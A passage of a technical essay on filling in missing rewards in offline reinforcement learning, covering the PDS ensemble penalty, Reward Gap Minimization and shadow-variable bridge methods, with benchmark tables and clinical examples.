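where m₀ is the average predicted reward of the labelled data and m₁ that of the unlabelled data. (They use the absolute value of m₀ and add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) If the averages are 0.55 and 0.44, k is 5. If the unlabelled average is half the labelled one, k is 12.5, and many labels will drop to zero.

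PDS behaves much like zero labelling when the labelled data are good and the unlabelled data look worse. When the unlabelled data look better, k is zero, and PDS behaves much like an ordinary reward model that uses the lowest of ten predictions.

This makes sense if the networks correctly predict which data are better, but they may not. The unlabelled average comes from the same networks whose errors the penalty should guard against, so if they overestimate the unlabelled rewards, the extra penalty disappears. In the earlier example, where the reward model predicts 0.9 for C, m₀ is 0.55 and m₁ is 0.9. k is therefore zero, and C keeps a label close to 0.9 as long as the networks roughly agree.

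### Results on Hopper and Walker2d

Hu and colleagues tested PDS with IQL, using 50,000 labelled transitions. The table shows the runs with 100,000 unlabelled ones.

| Robot | Labelled | Unlabelled | Zero labels | Prediction | PDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | medium | medium | 58.7 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 66.3 |
| Hopper | expert | random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper | random | expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
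| Walker2d | medium | medium | 70.8 | 71.4 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| Walker2d | expert | random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker2d | random | expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

PDS scored highest in five of the six rows and never collapsed, while zero labels and plain prediction each collapsed in at least one row. PDS's lead over prediction is small when the unlabelled data come from the expert, as would be expected if k was zero in those runs. On Hopper the lead is 7.6 points, little more than one standard error with five random seeds. The penalty seems to matter more when the labelled data come from the expert and the unlabelled data are random.

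An appendix helps to separate the effect of the penalty from the benefit of having ten networks. On Walker2d with expert labels and random unlabelled data, using an ensemble of ten networks as the reward model with no penalty scored 18.9, while PDS scored 77.6. On Hopper the scores were 39.4 and 61.5. Larger networks didn't close the gap either. So lowering the labels does seem to help when the labelled data is expert and the unlabelled data is random.

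How much they help is harder to say, because PDS scores 77.6 in the appendix and 39.5 in the main table for the same Walker2d pairing, and Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference. When they stopped training the ordinary reward model after two passes over the data, it reached 39.6 on this pairing, which matches PDS's score in the main table. On Hopper with expert labels, PDS does better than zero labels according to its appendix score but worse according to its main-table score.

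The last column, which gives the scores for training on the true rewards, is stranger. With random labelled data and expert unlabelled data, it shows 40.1 on Hopper, less than half the PDS score, and 15.8 on Walker2d, where PDS scored 101.4. A reward model is trained to reproduce the true reward, so a perfect one could have scored no better than this column. The filled-in labels must have helped for some reason other than accuracy. Networks trained only on random behaviour might have overestimated the expert's rewards, which would do no harm because it would make good transitions look even better. The size of the rewards could also matter, because doubling every reward makes IQL's exponential weights favour high-advantage actions much more strongly. Hu and colleagues test neither explanation.

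On tasks with rewards for success, PDS did better than prediction in some cases and about as well in others. It averaged 119.1 on the door and drawer tasks, compared with 105.5 for prediction and 113.0 for the true rewards, and nearly all of its lead over prediction came from opening the drawer. In the four versions of the medium AntMaze, it scored 40.0, 29.2, 53.2 and 42.5, compared with 26.2, 27.2, 20.2 and 42.2 for prediction. Zero labels combined with CDS, the filter that favours transitions with a high cautious value, were more competitive with PDS than prediction was, scoring 40.6, 37.2, 33.3 and 40.7.

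Zhang and colleagues still used this procedure in November 2026, as the fixed training step in a study of which rewards to label. Their results show that it works with more than one algorithm. When they chose states at random and trained with IQL, labeling 1.8% to 2.7% of the states was enough to reach 90% of the return achieved with all true rewards on two Maze2D tasks and HalfCheetah. With TD3+BC or CQL, 1.9% to 2.4% was enough on one of those mazes and HalfCheetah. The study did not include a reward model without a penalty, so it provides no new evidence about the penalty's effect.

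### Why two experiments disagree about zero labels

On Hopper, with random labelled data and expert unlabelled data, Hu and colleagues' result for zero labels conflicts with Yu and colleagues' result. The set-ups differ in several ways, but comparing all the runs helps narrow down the cause.

| Experiment | Algorithm | Labelled random | Unlabelled expert | Zero labels | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
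| Yu and colleagues | CQL | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 95.9 | 102.8 |
| Yu and colleagues | CQL | 10,000 | 100,000 | 81.8 | 96.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | CQL | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 71.9 |
| Hu and colleagues | IQL | 50,000 | 100,000 | 4.3 | 40.1 |

The amount of data matters. With only 10,000 expert transitions, zero labels also failed for Yu and colleagues, so neither the failure nor the success is peculiar to one research group's code.

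But the number of expert transitions can't be the whole explanation, because Hu and colleagues had 100,000 of them, as many as in the run that scored 81.8. The remaining differences are that Hu and colleagues used IQL and had five times as many random transitions with genuine, positive labels competing against the expert's zeros.

In the true-reward column, where every reward is correct, CQL scored 96.3 and IQL scored 40.1 with 100,000 expert transitions. Wrong labels cannot account for that gap, which suggests that the algorithm or its tuning is part of the explanation. Whatever held IQL back on this mixture of random and expert data probably also held it back with zero labels.

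The zeros made things worse because they rank the random behaviour above the expert's. This should hurt either algorithm's performance, but IQL's exponential weights may magnify the difference, while a strong enough penalty in CQL could outweigh it. Running IQL on Yu and colleagues' datasets, or CQL on Hu and colleagues', would show how much the algorithm contributes, but neither group did this.

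The result of 4.3 is therefore weak evidence that zero labels fail in general, and the 95.9 is weak evidence that they are safe when the unlabelled data are good. A lab with a few random labels and a moderate amount of expert data could get either result.

### When every network makes the same mistake

The main objection to PDS is that networks trained on the same labels can agree and still be wrong. Each network's prediction can be written as

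prediction = true reward + shared error + the network's own error

The spread of the predictions, σ, reflects only errors that differ between the networks. If all ten overestimate C by 0.7, that shared error does not change σ. Averaging the ten predictions shrinks independent errors by a factor of about three but does not reduce the shared error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about panels of automated judges, whose disagreement gives information about the errors of individual judges but not about an error they all share.

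Evidence that this happens in practice comes from language models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task to score text, producing 25 reward models of each size for every task. On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate. For example, the smallest models agreed with people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts 65.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

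The differences appeared when the reward models were used to choose between answers. A language model wrote several answers, and the one that a given reward model scored highest was selected. Reward models from the same initial training run also gave that answer high scores, while models from other runs scored it significantly lower. Two reward models from different runs ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. Ensemble members that all come from one run are therefore likely to make the same mistakes. Training the language model further against a reward model made the disagreements larger, especially when the constraint keeping the language model near its starting point was weak.

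Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. These did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members came from separate initial training runs did better than ensembles whose members shared one. But some errors remained in all the ensembles. Language models trained to write factually accurate summaries made them too short, and those trained for summary quality made them too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused stock formats. All five reward models gave these habits high scores, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

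The reward networks in PDS are small and share no pretraining, so they lack this source of agreement, but they do share their labels, architecture and loss function. If 3 units of the drug are toxic and no label reflects it, nothing would make any of the ten networks predict a low reward for C. A robot's reward models would share more if they all processed camera images through one pretrained vision network.

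One reply is to make the networks differ more from each other. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a system for choosing lists of items to show users, gives each reward model its own starting weights and its own part of the data stream, then subtracts a multiple of σ from the average score. But every part of the stream comes from the same logs, and the paper acknowledges that bias common to all the models stays uncorrected. The paper compares whole scoring systems with and without an ensemble, so it doesn't show what the penalty contributed.

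In an ensemble of reward models trained on people's comparisons, all of a model's scores for a question can shift by a constant without changing how it ranks two answers to that question. Two models could therefore make the same predictions for every comparison and still give very different scores, which would make σ meaningless. The lowest score would come from whichever model had the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Anyone who applied PDS to rewards learned from preferences would need something similar.

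A more modest reply is that PDS was meant to guard only against errors that come from having few labels, which differ from network to network, and not against errors of this kind. The appendix results suggest that errors from having few labels were a real problem with expert labels and random unlabelled data. On this view, σ is a lower bound on the uncertainty, so a large σ is a good reason to distrust a label, but a small σ is a reason to trust it only if the labelled data resemble the transition being labelled.

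### What a strong penalty costs

A penalty large enough to offset errors that the networks share would be large nearly everywhere. Suppose the ten networks predict between 0.85 and 0.95 for C, with a standard deviation of 0.03. k would have to be more than 8 to bring C's label below B's 0.6. The same k would lower the label of every other unlabelled transition with that spread by 0.24 or more, including those the networks predicted correctly.

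If C's true reward is 0.8, the policy loses as much by keeping to B as it would with zero labels, but the loss doesn't show up in the training results. With γ = 0.99, the policy's imputed and true returns are both 60, so the labels appear to have worked well. The experimenter would have to try C to find out how much the penalty had reduced the return.

Defenders of pessimism can answer that setting a label too high is worse than setting it too low. If the labels for A and B are left unchanged, a policy trained on labels that are too low can always choose B, whereas one that acts on a label of 0.9 may get an actual reward of 0.2. This argument is strong in a hospital but weaker for a team with a simulated robot, because the team can try the risky policy and discard it if it fails.

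The reply also depends on the labelled data containing good behaviour to fall back on. If the labelled data are random and the unlabelled data come from an expert, severe penalties lead to the same result as zero labels did in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The penalty also has to vary between transitions, because a uniform penalty, like any uniform error, would usually cancel out when policies are compared.

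### Limits on the labels and on the data

The simplest constraint is to clip predictions to the range of possible rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a prediction of 1.3 becomes 1. This never increases the error, because the true reward is inside the range. Clipping removes impossible values, which can badly distort the value estimates of many earlier steps. It does not correct errors within the range, such as a prediction of 0.9 for an action whose true reward is 0.2.

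A tighter limit would cap every filled-in reward at the highest recorded one. C's label could then be at most 0.6, so the labels would no longer favour C over B. This assumes that no unlabelled transition is better than the best labelled one, which is reasonable when the labels come from expert demonstrations. If they come from poor behaviour, the cap would give the same label to every unlabelled transition better than the best labelled one, and the labels would no longer distinguish good behaviour from excellent.

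Another option is to relabel only some transitions, for instance those where the ten networks agree, and drop the rest of the unlabelled data. An offline algorithm that avoids unrecorded actions would then also avoid the actions in the dropped data. This prevents errors where the networks disagree but, like the penalty, not where they agree on a wrong reward. It also discards information about the dynamics.

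Yu and colleagues tested how much harm labelling uncertain data with zero reward can do. On the door and drawer tasks, they filtered the data borrowed from other tasks so that 5%, 50% or 90% of it succeeded at the task in question, then labelled all of it zero. The labels therefore ranged from nearly all correct at 5% to nearly all wrong at 90%.

| Borrowed data that succeeded | Opening the door | Average over four tasks |
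|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0% | 21.4% |
| 50% | 57.3% | 54.3% |
| 90% | 73.3% | 57.4% |
| Unfiltered (59.5% on average) | 51.9% | 56.4% |

The policies with the most accurate labels did worst. This fits Yu and colleagues' argument that good recordings help a conservative algorithm even when their labels are wrong. The filtering also changed the amount of data, which may explain part of the drop. On the door-opening task, lowering the share of successes from 47.4% to 5% by removing only successes would mean discarding about 45% of the borrowed transitions. Still, the result is a reason not to choose transitions only by how well they can be labeled.

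### Corrections tied to an expert's behaviour

A different approach is to look at where the labels lead. If someone can demonstrate the task, a set of rewards is suspect when a policy trained on it behaves unlike the demonstration. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this idea into a method called Reward Gap Minimization (RGM). It starts from a dataset with rewards that may be wrong, plus a small amount of expert data, and learns a correction:

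corrected reward = given reward + Δr(s, a)

The method solves two problems, one inside the other. The inner one is ordinary offline learning with the corrected rewards and a penalty for straying from the dataset:

maximise (average corrected reward under d_π) − α × (distance between d_π and the dataset)

Here α is the penalty strength and d_π is the policy's occupancy. The outer problem adjusts Δr to bring the resulting occupancy as close as possible to the expert's.

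RGM avoids solving the inner problem from scratch after every small change to Δr, which would be very slow, by learning a value V(s) for each state. It uses V to calculate how often the best policy for the current rewards would visit each recorded transition, relative to how often that transition appears in the dataset. A classifier gives the same ratio for the expert. If a transition makes up 1% of the dataset and 4% of the expert data, the ideal classifier gives it a 20% chance of coming from the dataset, which implies a ratio of 4. The algorithm updates V quickly and Δr slowly, so that V stays close to the solution for the current correction. The final policy imitates the dataset, with each transition weighted by its ratio for the best policy.

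Li and colleagues tested the method on 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, with one expert trajectory per task. They created wrong rewards by reversing the sign of half or all of the rewards. The scores below are averages.

| Method | True rewards | Half reversed | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 58.2 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| IQL | 59.8 | 32.0 | 14.0 |
| CQL | 60.5 | 35.5 | −0.3 |
| RGM | 54.1 | 52.0 | 41.9 |

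RGM lost only 2 points when half of the rewards had the wrong sign, while the other algorithms lost at least 25. With true rewards, it scored 4 to 6 points lower than they did because it holds the policy to the expert's example. Imitating the dataset, which ignores rewards, scored 39.5. RGM scored well above imitation when half of the rewards were right but barely above it when all of them were wrong, even though RGM also had the expert trajectory.

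Reversed signs also differ from a reward model's errors because they affect recorded rewards everywhere, while a reward model's worst errors are likely to be in the unlabelled part of the data. Li and colleagues also ran a test closer to the present problem, in which they added recordings from other tasks to those of the target task. RGM, again with one expert trajectory from the target task, clearly outperformed both CDS and CDS combined with zero labels on simulated walkers and four-legged robots.

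RGM assumes that the expert behaves nearly as well as possible under the true reward. If so, it can correct errors that no ensemble would reveal. Suppose all ten networks predict a reward of 0.9 for C, but the expert always chooses B. A policy trained on the predictions would choose C, so RGM lowers C's reward relative to B's until the policy stops choosing it. RGM would do the same if C's true reward were 0.8 and the expert had never tried it. The correction relies on the expert's choices for its information about C, so any mistake in those choices carries over.

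The corrected rewards still depend on the given rewards away from the expert's path. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid, where the given rewards wrongly penalized the expert's route but correctly penalized some squares that were on fire. The correction removed the false penalty, and the agent continued to avoid the fire. The expert's path alone could not have shown which other squares were dangerous. If the given rewards had omitted the fire, the correction might not have fixed the omission, because a policy that follows the expert never reaches those squares.

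Li and colleagues point out that the need for expert data is a limitation. A robotics lab can usually record one good demonstration, but this is harder for a hospital with incomplete outcome data, because deciding which doctor's treatment to treat as expert requires knowing the outcomes.

### Limits on the policy

One can also leave the labels as they are and restrict how far the policy may depart from the data. Suppose the policy may visit no state and action more than c times as often as the dataset contains it. Then

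(imputed return − true return) ≤ c × (average overestimate across the dataset) / (1 − γ)

where the average counts an underestimate as zero. The limit works whether or not the networks agree, and it requires no estimate of uncertainty.

In the example with 45% A, 45% B and 10% C, a limit of c = 2 means that the policy can choose C at most 20% of the time. If it chooses B the rest of the time, its true return is between 0.48 and 0.68, whatever C's reward is. Compared with the old policy's 0.55, it could lose up to 0.07 or gain up to 0.13. Without the limit, a policy that always chose C could lose up to 0.55 or gain up to 0.45.

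This protection depends on the unlabelled action being rare in the data. If the recordings were 5% A, 5% B and 90% C, the same limit would allow the policy to choose A and B at most 10% of the time each. It would then have to choose C, whose reward is unknown, at least 80% of the time, so its return could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.91. Measuring the distance from the labelled transitions alone would avoid this, but it would rule out C even if C were the best action.

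Commonly used algorithms apply softer versions of this limit, and language-model training usually includes one too, a penalty for moving away from the original model. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this penalty does not correct the reward model's errors, and that developers want the policy to move away when the improvement is real. They found that the penalty and an ensemble of reward models work best together. For a given distance from the original model, training against an ensemble produced better answers than training against a single reward model.

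## The view that one must first model why rewards are missing

Using a reward model, with or without a penalty for uncertainty, means assuming that an unlabelled transition has about the same reward as similar labelled ones. The assumption fails when the reward affects whether anyone records it, as when patients skip a questionnaire because they feel worse. A model trained on the remaining answers overestimates how those patients are doing. On this view, one should work out why rewards are missing before filling them in.

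### Three ways for rewards to go missing

Let e(s, a, r) be the probability that a reward of r, earned by taking action a in state s, is recorded. Statisticians distinguish three cases.

- Rewards are *missing completely at random* if e is the same for every transition, as when a clerk misplaces one form in ten.
- They are *missing at random* if e depends on the state and action but not on the reward. A clinic might phone patients on a new drug more often than other patients, and so collect more of their answers, good and bad alike.
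- They are *missing not at random* if e depends on the reward even among transitions with the same state and action. Two patients may have the same laboratory results and the same treatment, and the one who feels worse may be less likely to answer.

Answers to a single questionnaire can be missing in more than one of these ways. *Relationship between reasons for intermittent missing patient-reported outcomes data*, a study of people with multiple myeloma, compared patients' reasons for missing a questionnaire with their quality of life at the time. Patients who missed it because of poor health were at high risk of a poor quality of life in 10 of 22 health domains. When patients had overlooked it, their scores were on average no different from before in 21 of the 22.

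Unless such reasons were recorded, the data usually can't show which case applies, because testing this would require the missing rewards. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* that the choice has to be based on knowledge of how the records were produced.

### A good fit to the wrong sample

Suppose 1,000 transitions share the same state and action, and each reward is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The hospital records 90% of the 0s but only 30% of the 1s, perhaps because patients who recover don't come back.

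| True reward | Transitions | Recorded | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| 1 | 500 | 150 | 350 |

The recorded rewards average 150/600 = 0.25, so a reward model trained with squared error predicts 0.25. No other prediction from state and action fits them better, and held-out recorded rewards also average 0.25, so the model passes the usual test. But the missing rewards average 350/400 = 0.875. Filling them in with 0.25 gives an overall mean of 0.25, half the true mean of 0.5.

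This problem differs from that of action C in the earlier example, which had no labels. Here labels are plentiful, but collecting ten times as many in the same way would make the estimate more precise without correcting its error. Ten reward networks would agree on the same wrong estimate, and lowering the filled-in labels as a precaution would increase the error, because the missing rewards are higher than the recorded ones.

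The bias can also change which policy looks best. If the hospital records another action's rewards completely at random and they average 0.4, the reward model ranks that action above this one, although that action's true average is lower.

Such reversals can happen even when the recording rates are the same for every action. With the rates in the table, a true average of p appears in the records as p/(3 − 2p). This keeps any two actions in the right order at a single step, but it shrinks middling averages more than high ones. A policy that earns 0.5 on each of two steps has a true total of 1 but appears to earn 0.5, while one that earns 0.05 and then 0.9 has a true total of 0.95 but appears to earn 0.77.

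### A proxy for the missing reward

Correcting the bias requires some information about the unrecorded rewards. *Nonparametric inference about mean functionals of nonignorable nonresponse data* (Li, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021) describes a study of children's mental health in which some teachers did not return their assessments. Whether a teacher responded might depend on how they would have assessed the child. But every child also had a report from a parent, which probably resembled the teacher's view and was unlikely to affect whether the teacher responded. Statisticians call such a proxy a shadow variable.

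Wei and colleagues observe that offline reinforcement learning often already has one: the next state. For patients who skip the questionnaire, the next state includes their next laboratory results, which partly reflect how well the treatment worked.

In the example, suppose that a good next state follows a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and a reward of 0 with probability 0.2. Adding the next state to the reward model's inputs reduces the error but does not remove it, because the predictions depend on how common each reward is among the recorded transitions, and selective recording distorts those frequencies. Of the 210 recorded transitions with a good next state, 120 have a reward of 1, so the model predicts 0.57 for a good next state. The same calculation gives 0.08 for a bad one. Filling in the missing rewards with these predictions gives an overall mean of 0.32, which is better than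 0.25 but still far too low.

The relationship in the other direction is intact. If recording depends only on the reward, 80% of the recorded 1s lead to a good state, just as 80% of the missing 1s do. Wei and colleagues therefore look for a bridge function b, a value for each next state that averages out to the reward:

E[ b(s, a, s′) | r, s, a ] = r

In the example this gives two equations, one for each reward:

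0.8 b(good) + 0.2 b(bad) = 1

0.2 b(good) + 0.8 b(bad) = 0

The solution is b(good) = 4/3 and b(bad) = −1/3. Of the 400 transitions with missing rewards, 290 lead to a good state and 110 to a bad one. The filled-in rewards therefore add up to 290 × 4/3 − 110 × 1/3 = 350, which is the number of missing 1s. Adding the 150 recorded 1s and dividing by 1,000 gives the true mean of 0.5.

No transition has a reward of 4/3 or −1/3, so these values are useless as guesses about individual rewards and are right only on average. Clipping them to the range from 0 to 1 would lower the estimate to 0.44, even though such clipping never makes an ordinary prediction less accurate.

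### Four conditions

The method depends on four assumptions, which have to hold for every state and action.

Exclusion means that once the state, action and reward are known, the next state provides no further information about whether the reward was recorded. The 80% and 20% found in transitions with recorded rewards therefore also apply to those with missing rewards.

Relevance means that the next state carries information about the reward beyond what the state and action already give. For two rewards and two next states, the formula in Li, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen's paper reduces to

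b(good) = (1 − q₀) / (q₁ − q₀) and b(bad) = −q₀ / (q₁ − q₀)

where q₁ and q₀ are the probabilities of a good next state after rewards of 1 and 0. If they were 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, b would be 5.5 and −4.5. The average would still be right, but the filled-in values would vary so much that it would take more than 50 times as many of them to average out the noise.

Positivity means that every possible reward gets recorded at least some of the time. If the hospital never recorded a reward of 1, nobody could learn which next states follow it.

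Completeness means, roughly, that the next state can distinguish all the possible rewards. Two kinds of next state are enough for two rewards. Three rewards would give three equations in only two unknowns, which usually have no solution and therefore no bridge. Wei and colleagues assume that exactly one bridge exists, but Li, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that the bridge doesn't have to be unique for estimating a mean, as long as one exists, because all solutions give the same answer.

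When completeness fails, a proxy can still narrow the worst-case bounds. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) studied customers whose opinion of a service affected whether they rated it. They used language models to assess customers' conversations with staff, and treated the assessments as proxies for the missing ratings. In experiments with real conversations and partly simulated data, the bounds on the average rating were about 89% narrower than without a proxy.

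### From the bridge to a policy's return

Wei and colleagues use the bridge to evaluate a given policy, not to train one. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step of the episode:

1. Fit the bridge on the transitions with recorded rewards.
2. Keep those rewards and fill in the others with b(s, a, s′).
3. Add the estimated value of the next state under the policy.
4. Fit a function of state and action to these totals, average it over the policy's choices, and move one step earlier.

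The estimated return is the average value of the starting states. The fourth step makes values such as 4/3 and −1/3 usable by fitting a function of state and action, which averages over the next states.

With 48 measurements per patient, there are too many equations for b to write out one by one. The algorithm instead trains a second function to find combinations of reward, state and action where b is wrong on average, and trains b to eliminate them. The paper's error bound grows with the square of the number of steps, and in proportion to a measure of how different two bridges can be while satisfying the equation almost equally well. A weak proxy makes this measure larger.

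The policy may also depend on whether the previous reward was recorded. For example, a doctor might give a lower dose when the last outcome is unknown. The algorithm allows for this by including this information in the state.

### Simulations and sepsis records

Wei and colleagues compared their bridge method with several alternatives in a simulation where higher rewards were more likely to be recorded. They varied the number of eight-step episodes from 64 to 2,048 and the share of missing rewards from about 20% to 80%. The bridge method had the smallest mean squared error throughout. With 512 episodes, its error was around 0.01, while the best alternative's was above 0.1 even with only 20% of rewards missing. When they made the reward a nearly linear function of the states, the gap narrowed, and ordinary imputation did about as well as the bridge method with 80% missing.

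With 32-step episodes, imputation's squared error passed 100 million, equivalent to an error of 10,000 in the return. Rewards in that simulation never exceed 1.1, so the true return can't be more than about 35. Selective recording cannot produce an error that large. The fitted functions must have become unstable, so this result provides little evidence about how much ignoring missingness increases error.

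The team then studied 13,943 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. Each patient was followed for ten four-hour periods. The reward was the fall in a patient's SOFA score, which measures organ failure on a scale from 0 to 24. All the rewards were known, and the researchers hid some, mostly low ones. The table shows the estimated return of one treatment policy.

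| Method | 20% missing | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true rewards | 2.94 | 2.81 | 2.46 | 2.32 |
| Bridge | 2.99 | 3.39 | 3.81 | 4.98 |
| Weighting | 4.15 | 5.58 | 7.10 | 11.91 |
| Recorded rewards only | 4.54 | 5.81 | 7.33 | 11.76 |
| Reward model | 6.22 | 9.55 | 13.17 | 20.02 |

(The top row changes because the policy lowers the dose after a missing reward.)

The bridge's estimate was the closest to the reference value at every level of missingness, but with 80% of the rewards missing it was more than twice that value. Its standard error was only 0.03, because the standard error reflects differences between patients and not the bias. The reward model's estimate of 20.02 is barely possible, since it would mean that the average patient's score fell by 20 points out of a maximum of 24.

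The comparison also favours the bridge for a reason unrelated to missingness. The reward model predicted rewards from the state and action alone, while the bridge also used the next state. Because the state includes the SOFA score, the missing reward can be calculated from two successive states by subtraction. A reward model with the same inputs could have learned to subtract, and selective recording would then hardly have mattered. The simulation has a milder version of this problem, because its reward depends only on the two states, the action and a little noise. Neither experiment tests a case like the questionnaire, where laboratory results are only weak evidence of the answer.

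### Weighting by the chance of being recorded

Wang and colleagues dealt with patients who drop out of the record, for example because the hospital discharges them early. The reward and the next state are then both missing, so the next state can't serve as a proxy. Their method weights each recorded transition by one divided by its probability of being recorded. In the example, each recorded reward of 1 counts as 1/0.3 transitions and each recorded reward of 0 as 1/0.9, which restores 500 of each.

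The difficulty is that nobody knows the 0.3 and the 0.9, and estimating them again takes a proxy. If the next state were available, one would choose the weights so that the recorded transitions add up to the right number of good and bad next states:

120 w₁ + 90 w₀ = 500

30 w₁ + 360 w₀ = 500

The solution is w₁ = 1/0.3 and w₀ = 1/0.9. Weighting and the bridge therefore use the same information from the proxy, but weighting needs a model of how recording works, and its estimates become erratic when some recording probabilities are small. For their sepsis patients, Wang and colleagues used the previous consciousness score as the proxy. They reason that this score helps explain a patient's present health but does not help predict discharge once present health is known. That is debatable, since a doctor might well wait until a patient has been alert for some time before discharging them.

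They prove that evaluation using only the recorded transitions remains accurate, given enough data, when rewards are missing at random, but can be biased otherwise. This bias appeared in their simulations when dropout depended on the reward. With 500 episodes of ten steps, the unweighted method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true return 90.4% of the time. With 1,000 episodes, this coverage fell to 82.0% because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. With weighting, coverage stayed at 93% to 94%.

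Weighting changed little on the original sepsis records, where about 72% of patients had incomplete data. The estimate for the best-scoring policy rose from 5.00 to 5.12, with a standard error of 0.61. Wang and colleagues also simulated dropout in 4,490 complete records so that they would have a known answer.

| Policy | Complete data | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' behaviour (fitted) | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
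| DQN | 2.16 | 1.44 | 2.23 |
| Dueling DQN | 2.37 | 1.67 | 2.45 |
| BCQ | 2.09 | 1.40 | 2.15 |

The last three are policies trained with different algorithms. Weighting removed most of the bias. But the unweighted estimates were all too low by similar amounts, between 0.57 and 0.72, and ranked the four policies correctly. Someone who only wanted to choose a policy would have made the same choice without the correction.

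### When exclusion fails

Exclusion is the hardest condition to defend, and when it fails, the corrected estimate can be worse than the uncorrected one. If staff in the example were half as likely to record a reward when the next state is bad, whatever the reward was, a good state would follow 89% of the recorded 1s and 33% of the recorded 0s. The bridge would then be 1.2 for a good next state and −0.6 for a bad one, and the estimated mean would be 0.30. The plain average of the recorded rewards would be 0.33, which is closer to the true mean of 0.5.

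No one could detect the mistake from the data. Solving for the recording probabilities gives 0.45 for a reward of 1 and 0.39 for a reward of 0, both of which are plausible.

This could easily happen in a hospital. A nurse may see the next laboratory results before deciding whether to follow up on a missing questionnaire. A complication that the state doesn't include may keep a patient from answering and also worsen the next results. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that such unobserved influences can bias their estimates, and they suggest testing how much the results change when the assumptions fail by a given amount.

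*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) gives a reason to expect that good proxies will be hard to find whenever a careful decision-maker controls which outcomes appear. A German bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 credit applications, so it knew who repaid only among those 4,000. An earlier analysis, which Bücker co-wrote, used months at the current address as the proxy because it had almost no effect on acceptance. But it also had almost no connection with repayment, scoring 0.33 on a test of relevance where the usual minimum is 10. Of the 13 recorded characteristics, only the credit bureau score passed that test, and it was also among the strongest influences on acceptance. A lender that wants to avoid defaults uses whatever predicts them, which leaves few good predictors that could satisfy exclusion. The same problem may arise when doctors decide which patients to test.

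Using a weak proxy can produce larger errors than ignoring the missingness. In Bücker's simulations, a bridge-type estimator with 500 observations and a proxy correlation of 0.05 had a median error of 0.73, compared with 0.50 for ignoring the missingness. With 8,000 observations and a correlation of 0.5, the bridge estimator's error fell to 0.025. A version that penalises extreme solutions did better than ignoring the missingness in all 15 settings. Analysts can check the proxy's relevance, but not exclusion, on the recorded data beforehand.

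### Selection and extrapolation

All of these methods are limited by positivity, the requirement that every transition have some minimum chance of being recorded. Wang and colleagues introduce their topic with film viewers who rate only what they enjoy, so low ratings never appear. Taken literally, this example violates their own method's positivity requirement, because reweighting the recorded ratings cannot account for low ratings when none were recorded.

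Near-failures also reduce precision. The German bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so a few accepted new customers had to represent many rejected ones. The largest weight was 307, and the 4,000 accepted applications carried about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones.

Rewards for action C have zero probability of being recorded, whatever their value, so its bridge can't be learned. Applying the bridge from A and B to the states that follow C would assume that the next state reflects the reward in the same way after all three actions. If C is a toxic dose that improves the laboratory results while making the patient feel worse, that bridge would give C a high reward. Modelling why rewards are missing can therefore correct a biased selection of labels, but it does not justify extrapolating to actions with no labels.

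Wei and colleagues' guarantee also requires that the policy's probability of choosing an action exceed the behaviour policy's by only a limited factor, which must shrink towards 1 as the episode goes on. In a long episode, the guarantee therefore covers only policies that end up acting much like the behaviour policy.

### What multiple imputation adds

Multiple imputation, a standard technique in statistics, avoids treating a filled-in reward as if it were a recorded one. *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* (Chasalow, Wu and Murphy, 2025) summarises the procedure as fitting a probability model to the observed data, drawing several plausible sets of missing values from it, analysing each completed dataset, and combining the results. The paper's experiments concern missing states, with all rewards observed, but the procedure is the same for missing rewards.

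The return is a sum of rewards, so averaging over many imputations gives about the same estimate as filling in the mean once. The advantage of many imputations is that they measure uncertainty accurately if the model for the missing values is right. Training a policy on each completed dataset would also show whether the recommended treatment depends on which values were drawn.

Most uses of the technique assume that values are missing at random, which leaves the bias in place. In the example, it would draw a 1 for about a quarter of the missing rewards each time. The combined estimate would be 0.25, with a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.28, well below the true value of 0.5.

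*Cancer survivors not participating in observational patient-reported outcome studies* shows that such an imputation may change the results only slightly. People who declined the surveys had lower survival than participants. The researchers filled in the missing scores of 3,348 non-participants using the scores of participants with similar characteristics, and average functioning fell by only 0.5 to 1.3 points on scales that run to 100. This corrects only for recorded characteristics. If people declined because they felt worse than others with the same characteristics, the true difference is larger, and the imputed data can't show by how much.

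Multiple imputation can allow for missingness that depends on the reward if the analyst specifies that dependence. For instance, the analyst might assume that the odds of a 1 are three times as high among the missing rewards as among the recorded ones, which raises the estimated mean from 0.25 to 0.35. To reach the true mean of 0.5, the analyst would have to assume odds 21 times as high, and the recorded rewards alone give no reason to choose that figure.

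## Does a rising return on filled-in rewards show real progress?

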